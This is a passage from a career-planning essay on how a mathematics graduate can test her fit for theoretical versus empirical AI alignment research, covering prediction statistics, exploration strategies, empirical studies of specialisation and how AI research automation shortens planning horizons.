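| 1 standard deviation below average | 36% | 4% | 11% | 0.3% |
| Average | 50% | 9% | 50% | 6% |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 64% | 16% | 89% | 36% |

So a person who does clearly badly on one good test still has more than a one in three chance of being above average. Her chance of being exceptional falls proportionally more, from 10% to 4%. That drop matters in research because a few people produce much of the output. 80,000 Hours cites a study of leaders in several fields in which the top 10% made about half of the contributions.

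Schmidt and Hunter report that output in managerial and professional jobs has a standard deviation of about 48% of the average. An estimate 0.33 standard deviations above average therefore means about 16% more output, or a personal fit of 1.16. If research output is as unequal as in the study that 80,000 Hours cites, the 16% chance of reaching the top tenth raises the fit to about 1.25. Neither figure would outweigh a large difference in importance between directions. In the earlier example of directions worth 10 and 6 units, a fit of 1.25 raises the second to only 7.5.

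Several tests together are much more informative. If the tests have nothing in common except that each tracks performance, the average of k tests has a correlation with performance of

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r²)

For four tests with r = 0.33, this is 0.57. The right-hand columns of the table show the effect when all four results agree, which happens less often than people expect. If the tests' errors are independent, someone who is truly average will often do well on two tests and badly on the other two.

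Real tests usually measure some of the same things besides research ability. Someone who writes well may do well on four written tests without being good at research. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the average of four correlates with performance at only 0.42, and adding more tests of that kind would never raise this above 0.47. Even very different methods overlap. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between ability tests and work samples at 0.38. If ability tests correlate with performance at 0.31 and work samples at 0.33, as newer estimates suggest, the two combined reach about 0.39, which isn't much better than the work sample alone.

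All these figures are relative to the other people who took the test, so the graduate needs to know who those people were, as with a mentor's ranking.

### Practice and aptitude

One objection to all short tests of fit is that they measure what someone has already practised, while fit is about how well they would perform after practice. A person who has programmed since the age of 12 will beat a beginner on a two-week empirical project, even if the beginner would be better after three years.

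This is a serious problem for someone choosing between directions. The graduate has spent several years on proofs and much less time on experiments. If a theorist ranks her above most newcomers to theory and an empirical researcher ranks her in the middle of newcomers to empirical work, the difference may only reflect her training in mathematics. She can reduce the problem by asking each of them to compare her to people with similar training, though a researcher who has supervised few mathematicians won't be able to make that comparison.

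The objection is weaker when the aim is to predict performance within one direction. Past practice is partly a sign of interest and persistence, which the person will probably still have next year, and the publication record predicted performance fairly well at MATS even though it measures past work. In ordinary jobs, years of experience also have a correlation of just 0.07 with performance, but most of those workers already knew the basics. Going from no practice to six months of it probably makes a much larger difference than going from five years to ten.

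One reply to the objection is 80,000 Hours' advice to look at rate of improvement more than current level. Its claim that rate of improvement is "probably a better predictor of long-term success" is plausible, but it gives no source. Improvement is also harder to measure than current skill, because it is a difference between two scores and includes the errors in both.

For example, suppose newcomers' starting skill has a standard deviation of 1, their true improvement over 12 weeks has a standard deviation of 0.4, and each weekly score includes random error with a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference between the first and last scores then has a correlation of only 0.33 with true improvement. So even if true improvement predicted later success perfectly, this difference would predict it no better than an ordinary work sample does. Fitting a line through all 12 weekly scores raises the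 correlation to about 0.48, assuming that people improve steadily.

Comparing the first score with the last is also sensitive to early luck. Someone who has an unlucky first week will appear to improve quickly even if she learns nothing, and someone whose first project happened to work will appear not to improve. It helps to spend perhaps 20 hours learning the tools before the first score that counts, because everyone improves quickly during those hours, at a rate that depends a lot on what they already knew.

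The graduate can apply this to the logs she already keeps. For theoretical work, she could count the hints she needs on each new lemma over three months, using lemmas of similar difficulty. For empirical work, she could ask a researcher to grade each choice of experiment without knowing their order. If the later choices get clearly better grades, and she had learned the tools before the first one, practice before the test is unlikely to explain the improvement. Her current skill and rate of improvement are both worth recording. If she is behind but improving quickly, she has a good reason to run another test before giving up. If she is ahead but not improving, the result is harder to interpret, since she may have stopped learning or may only need harder problems.

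### From comparing people to comparing directions

The hiring studies and the MATS analyses described here all compare different people doing the same kind of work, not how the same person does in two directions, which is what the graduate needs to know. This would be difficult to study because most people specialise, so nobody sees how they would have done in the other direction. Researchers would have to test newcomers in both directions and then assign them to one at random, or follow the few who later spend years in each.

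A test in one direction predicts performance in that direction better than it predicts the difference in performance between two directions, particularly if the same qualities help in both. For example, if performance in theory has a correlation of 0.5 with performance in empirical work, a test that correlates 0.33 with theory performance correlates only about 0.17 with the difference. Adding an equally good empirical test raises this to about 0.24.

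If the graduate starts with the same beliefs as before, but early results have a correlation of only 0.17 with later performance, the ten-year gain from a two-week test falls from 0.55 of a year's output to about 0.10. The test still takes up 0.04 of a year's output. Testing both directions gains about 0.27 and takes up 0.08.

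## How long to explore before specialising

The gains in these examples depend on the graduate spending ten years using what she learned. Much longer trials would be worthwhile if she had 30 years ahead of her, but only very short ones would be if she had two.

### The two cases

Someone who has just started knows least about where she fits and has the most years left to use what she learns. 80,000 Hours adds that trying things is easier for young people, since they can take internships and employers expect them to change jobs. The possible gain is also large. If exploring led her to a direction twice as good as her current favourite, she could spend half her career looking and still do as much good as if she had started on the favourite. 80,000 Hours argues that some careers do 10 or 100 times as much good as others, but those ratios compare whole careers and include the importance of the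 problem. Her fit for two kinds of alignment research is unlikely to differ by nearly that much.

The case for specialising early starts from the fact that researchers improve with practice. Suppose a researcher's output grows by 15% with each year of practice, over ten years. If only practice in the same direction counts, spending the first year elsewhere loses her the output of her tenth year of practice, which is 3.5 times that of her first and 17% of the ten-year total. If all research experience helps equally, she loses only a beginner's output, or 5% of the total. 80,000 Hours treats rising productivity as a reason why exploring early sacrifices little output, which is right only to the extent that skills carry over. Clear writing carries over from theory to experiments, but skill at finding proofs probably helps little with debugging a training run.

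Short trials can also mislead her, given the weak correlations in the previous section. Two years in one direction would show her things that no two-week test can, such as whether her ideas improve, so committing is also a way of testing. The work may also be urgent. 80,000 Hours points out that exploring delays a person's impact, which is a serious drawback for anyone trying to shape a technology that will be harder to influence later.

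### The 37% rule

A puzzle called the secretary problem seems to show how long to look before choosing. An employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order, learns only how each compares with those already seen, and must accept or reject each on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should reject the first 37% and then hire the next one who is better than all of them. With many candidates, this succeeds about 37% of the time.

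Over a 40-year career, the rule would mean spending almost 15 years trying things. 80,000 Hours thinks this is far too long, partly because in the puzzle, searching has no downside and second best counts as a total failure. Dropping the second assumption makes the best search much shorter. Suppose there are 100 options, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the searcher wants the highest expected value. Rejecting the first 37 gets her about 0.80 on average, because she often has to take whatever comes last, while rejecting only the first nine gets her about 0.90.

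The graduate can also return to empirical work after a theory project, whereas the 37% rule assumes that a rejected candidate is gone. This is a reason to explore longer. But she already knows something about her options, which is a reason to explore less, and 80,000 Hours judges that the adjustments together favour much less exploration than the rule suggests.

The puzzle also assumes that one interview ranks a candidate without error. Her tests are noisy, so she has to decide how many times to test each direction as well as how many directions to try. And with only three kinds of work to choose from, she would have to reject the first one she tried under the rule, however well it went.

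### Bandits and the Gittins index

Her situation is closer to a bandit problem, named after slot machines, which were once known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and each pull gives a payout and a little information about that machine. Exploring therefore means risking a lower payout from a machine that turns out to be worse.

The mathematician John Gittins showed that, under certain conditions, the gambler can do best by giving each machine a number and always playing the machine with the highest. This number, now called the Gittins index, is the guaranteed income that would leave the gambler indifferent between taking it now and playing the machine with the option of switching to that income later.

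Suppose empirical work is certain to be worth 1 unit a year to the graduate. Theory has a 20% chance of being worth 2 a year and an 80% chance of being worth 0.4, and a year of theory would show which. On average it is worth only 0.72. Suppose also that each year there is a 10% chance that the work ends for good, so she can expect ten years of it. The index g for theory then satisfies

g = 0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × g)

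The trial year gets a tenth of the weight. In later years she stays in theory if it suits her and takes the guaranteed g if it doesn't. Solving this gives an index of g = 1.54, which is higher than the 1 she gets from empirical work, so she should try theory first even though it is worse on average. If the work had a 50% chance of ending each year, she could expect only two years of it. The index would then fall to 0.93, and she should stay with empirical work.

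Gittins's result still holds if she gets better at a direction by working in it. It fails if changing direction is itself disruptive, such as when she has to move to another city, or if a direction changes while she is away from it. It also requires that she can learn nothing about one direction from her results in another, which is rarely true of research. For example, if she finds during a theory project that she is careless with definitions, she should also expect to do worse at conceptual work.

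### How economists model job matching

Economists apply similar ideas to real careers. *Job Matching and the Theory of Turnover* (Jovanovic, 1979) introduced a model in which nobody knows at first how well a worker and a job match, and the worker's output gradually reveals it. People leave when their estimate of the match falls too low, which helps explain why new employees quit more often than established ones. Robert Miller used the Gittins index to extend the idea to occupations in 1984, and his model implies that young workers should try riskier occupations first. Later work by Jonathan James allows for correlated learning, in which a result in one occupation changes a worker's expectations of others.

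People also find out faster in some jobs than in others whether they are good at the work. Antonovics and Golan, in *Experimentation and job choice*, built an index of how much different American occupations reveal about workers' skills, and found career patterns consistent with people accepting lower wages to learn what they are good at. This favours testing empirical work early, because the graduate learns more about her fit from a weekend of it than from a weekend of theory.

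*Wage and Job Mobility of Young Workers* finds that differences in match quality can't account for people leaving a job after more than two or three years, which gives a rough idea of how long it takes to learn whether a job fits. If research is similar, waiting for a fourth year to find out whether a direction fits is probably a mistake. But learning may well be slower in research, because the models assume that output steadily reveals the match, and a conceptual researcher can work for years without anyone agreeing on what the output was worth.

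### Two strategies from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours recommends two ways of exploring. It usually prefers ranking the options by how good they would be if they went unusually well, say in the best 10% of cases, and trying the top one first. If a person is on track for that outcome, they continue, and if not, they move to the next option on the list.

Suppose the graduate expects 1 unit a year from empirical work, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 0.8 from theory, with a standard deviation of 0.95. (These figures match her earlier beliefs about the difference between the two.) If she compares the best 10% of cases, which start at 1.38 for empirical work and 2.02 for theory, she would try theory first. 80,000 Hours suggests aiming at the best 5% of cases at the start of a career, then at the best 20% if nothing has worked out, and eventually at the most likely outcome. At that last stage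 she would choose empirical work.

The strategy makes sense only if she can recover from failure, so she needs savings or a job to return to. She also has to notice that she is failing, which is difficult in theoretical research because even someone well suited to it can easily go eight weeks without a large insight. Unless she sets a date for giving up, she could spend years waiting for a top-10% outcome.

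The other strategy is to plan on trying several paths and choose afterwards. 80,000 Hours considers it reasonable for people focused on impact to spend 5–20% of a career, or two to eight years, exploring. Ordering the options well makes this less risky. For example, someone can try an unusual project for a year or two after university and then go to graduate school, which puts them back on a standard path. The reverse order is riskier because academia is hard to re-enter after leaving, though less so in computer science.

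Jess, a maths and philosophy graduate in an 80,000 Hours case study, spent several months in finance and confirmed that she disliked it. She then spent more months on nonprofit work and on reading about research areas. Her many conversations with academics eventually led to a PhD offer in psychology.

The 5–20% figure is for choosing a whole career, and the graduate has already narrowed hers to alignment research. If she expects to spend ten more years in the field, the same share would be six months to two years. Even that may be too long for choosing among directions that share many skills. 80,000 Hours prefers the upside strategy for anyone who can already name a promising long shot, because sampling means years without committing.

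### What studies of real careers found

English students apply to university to study one subject, while Scottish students typically spend two years on several before choosing, which creates something close to a natural experiment on early specialisation. *Discovering One's Talent* (Malamud, 2009) compares how often the two groups later took jobs unrelated to their degrees. Scottish graduates should switch more if a degree mostly teaches skills, because they have less specialised skill to lose. But if trying subjects teaches students about their fit, English graduates should switch more, because more of them will have chosen the wrong subject.

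English graduates, who specialised earlier, switched more than Scottish graduates. Malamud used university records, mainly for people who finished their degrees in 1980, and a survey of some 8,000 graduates six years later. His preferred estimate is that specialising late reduced switching by about six percentage points, compared with a Scottish rate of about 42%. He also compared England with Wales, and graduate students in England with those in Scotland, and found no difference in either case, where the timing of specialisation was the same.

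This is good evidence that sampling subjects helps some people avoid a wrong choice. However, it concerns two years of supervised courses, and it measures whether people stayed in their field rather than how well they did in it. A wrong choice may also do less harm than it seems to. Malamud's *Breadth vs. Depth* reports that people who switched earned less at first, but their wages grew faster and the gap disappeared after several years.

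Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, studied 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists, all of whom had already chosen their careers. They looked for "hot streaks", periods when a person produces several of their most successful works close together. They also measured how varied each person's work was, on a scale from 0 (all on one topic) to 1 (every piece on a different topic). Six papers split evenly among three topics would score about 0.61.

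People's work was unusually varied before a hot streak and unusually focused during it. The chemist John Fenn's work scored 0.55 for variety before his hot streak and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on the technique that won him a Nobel Prize. For scientists, exploration followed by focus raised the chance of a hot streak starting by 19% over the baseline. Exploration alone and focus alone were each associated with a lower chance than usual.

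A 19% rise is modest, since it would turn a 10% chance into about 12%. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a scientist who has just found something important has good reason to concentrate on it. Fenn was a trained chemist who moved between topics within chemistry. The study supports trying several problems within empirical work at least as strongly as it supports trying both experiments and proofs.

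*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on almost 35,000 top performers in sport, science, music and chess. World-class adult performers tended to have practised several disciplines when young and to have improved slowly at first. The best young performers tended to specialise early, and they were mostly different people from the best adults.

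Selection could explain part of this pattern, as with the coding scores at MATS. Adults who reached world class with little early practice must have had other advantages, so specialised practice could look harmful among the elite even if it helps most beginners. The review gives the graduate a reason not to worry much about slow early progress. But it is mostly about childhood and adolescence, so it is weak evidence about how a 23-year-old should spend her next six months.

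The only randomised study of the four is about quitting. The economist Steven Levitt invited people who couldn't decide whether to make a major change in their lives to settle the question by flipping a coin, and 22,500 did. He asked them two and six months later whether they had made the change and how happy they were. According to 80,000 Hours, making a change on an important question raised happiness by 2.2 points out of ten.

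People could ignore the coin, so the result applies to those whose decisions it changed. They had volunteered for the study and reported their own happiness, and 80,000 Hours wouldn't be surprised to see a smaller effect if the study were repeated. The study also can't show whether anyone became better at their work. But it suggests that people who are still torn after long thought have often waited too long to leave. That is relevant to a researcher two years into a direction that is going only moderately well, but not to a newcomer comparing two directions she has barely tried.

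### The break-even horizon

None of the four studies gives the graduate a number of weeks for exploring, but she can use the earlier formula for the value of a test to calculate how long she has to keep working after a test to make up for the output she loses during it. She divides that lost output by the expected gain in each later year. The table uses her earlier beliefs, in which theory is worth 0.2 less a year than empirical work and the difference has a standard deviation of 1.

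| Test | Output given up, in years | Gain per later year | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, r = 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.055 | 0.7 years |
| Two weeks, r = 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 3.8 years |
| Six months, r = 0.6, no other output | 0.50 | 0.153 | 3.3 years |
| Six months, r = 0.6, half her normal output | 0.25 | 0.153 | 1.6 years |

A decent two-week test makes up for the time it takes within nine months, but one that barely distinguishes between the directions needs almost four years. How long the six-month trial needs depends mostly on what she produces during it. If she writes a useful paper during a fellowship, she loses much less productive time than she would in six months of private study.

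A longer trial also leaves less time to use its result. A six-month trial with no other output is much more accurate than the good two-week test, but she would gain more from it only if she has more than about five and a half years, counting from today.

### If AI does most of the research

Until recently, a graduate could assume she was planning for a whole career. Many researchers now doubt this, and forecasts made in 2026 vary widely. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sets March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert forecast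 of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, given that it arrives before 2100. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast, and AI could automate most research long before it beats professionals at everything else. None of these dates is an estimate of when a human alignment researcher would stop being useful, but they can give rough horizons. Suppose Clark's "by 2027" means by the end of that year, the risk continues at the same pace after 2028, and human research loses all its value on the day the forecast event happens. The graduate could then expect about 2.3 more years of useful work. That is long enough to make the good two-week test worth doing, but not the weak one or six months with no output. With 20 years, every test in the table is worth doing.

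If she is unsure which forecast to believe, she should use the average number of years rather than the most likely one, because the gain from a trial grows in proportion to the time left. Suppose she thinks two years and 20 years are equally likely. After a six-month trial she would have 10.5 years left on average, and would gain 1.6 years' output for the 0.5 she gave up. She can give earlier years more weight if she believes that work done soon matters more. In this example, the trial is no longer worthwhile if a year of work within the next two years matters more than about five times as much as a later year. Some people who expect AI to advance very quickly do give early work that much weight, and a long trial with no output makes little sense for them.

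On a short horizon, her fit would also depend more on her present skill and less on her rate of improvement, because she would have little time to improve. If she can already prove things but can't yet run a good experiment, theory might be the better choice for two years even if empirical work would suit her better over ten. Still, shorter timelines don't necessarily mean people should work on AI right now, as the career adviser Alex Lawsen discusses in an 80,000 Hours interview.

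AI may also take over some research tasks years before others. In the August 2026 study described earlier, agents beat researchers' ideas on measured alignment failures. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs of their agents from one researcher's idea each, and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The runs with human ideas did no better. The 28 researchers who supplied the ideas had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and the graduate would have to specialise in this kind of work until 2029 to have as much experience. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

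The agents also worked on a large model. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Both figures cover only the ten failures in the study. Anthropic had already reported in April that its agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

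Human ideas still matter. All the agents first read a survey of published research, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used one technique from that literature. In a single run without the survey, they closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. Chen and colleagues found that optimising for only one benchmark didn't produce results that generalised, so somebody has to assemble a varied set of benchmarks. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which describes the evidence fairly. The agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and they would progress much more slowly on failures that appear only after an AI system has worked for days.

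So the graduate should be wary of specialising in new training methods for failures that already have good benchmarks. Deciding which failures to look for, and whether a measurement shows what it seems to, will probably remain useful for longer. She could test her fit for this work in about 40 hours. She picks a behaviour that has no benchmark, defines it, and writes 50 test cases. An agent then tries to make a small model pass them. If the model passes, she looks for conversations in which it still behaves badly, writes a second set of cases, and asks a researcher whether it is better than the first.

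A weak test of a lasting skill can be more useful than a good test of a skill that AI will soon replace. A two-week coding test with r = 0.33 gains 0.055 of a year's output if the result stays relevant for one year, while a two-week test of judgment with r = 0.2 gains about 0.083 if the result stays relevant for five years. Nobody knows which skills will last, though. Agents failed at choosing and interpreting experiments in the two NeurIPS projects, but a model released next year may succeed.

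Someone who expects to have only two years left to contribute has good reason to skip long trials that produce nothing. A good two-week test is still worth doing, because they would have less time to recover from choosing the wrong direction.

### Plans that combine the two

The graduate can start with a two-week test of each direction and use the results to decide whether a longer trial is worthwhile. Suppose the result of a six-month trial with no other output would have a correlation of 0.6 with whatever she is still unsure about after the short test. If she would have ten years of work after the trial, it is worth doing as long as her estimates for the two directions are within about 0.55 units a year of each other, or within about 0.24 if she would have only four years. If the gap is larger, she should commit to the favourite straight away.

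After committing, she could keep half a day a week for the other direction. That is a tenth of her working time, or about five weeks a year, which is enough for two more short tests. Some jobs make this easier. 80,000 Hours suggests small organisations, where people practise many different skills. On a small empirical team, she might learn something about her fit for conceptual work by volunteering to write a project's threat model, or about her fit for theory by volunteering to formalise the property the project measures.

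She also puts review dates in her calendar. Bye suggests reviewing about once a year, which suits a long career, but every six months is better if her horizon may be only three years. It's also worth reviewing early whenever an AI system becomes able to do the task that fills most of her week. She doesn't revisit the question between reviews, because constantly considering other options has downsides too, which Lawsen also discusses in the interview.

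Before each period starts, she writes down what would make her change direction. For example, she might write, "By 1 April I'll have finished two projects. I'll move to theory if an empirical researcher who has seen both would hire most of the newcomers they've supervised ahead of me, and a theorist wants to keep working with me." If only one of the two conditions is met, she stays where she is until the next review. If she has been equally torn at three reviews in a row, Levitt's result is a reason to try the change, starting with a three-month collaboration that she can leave.
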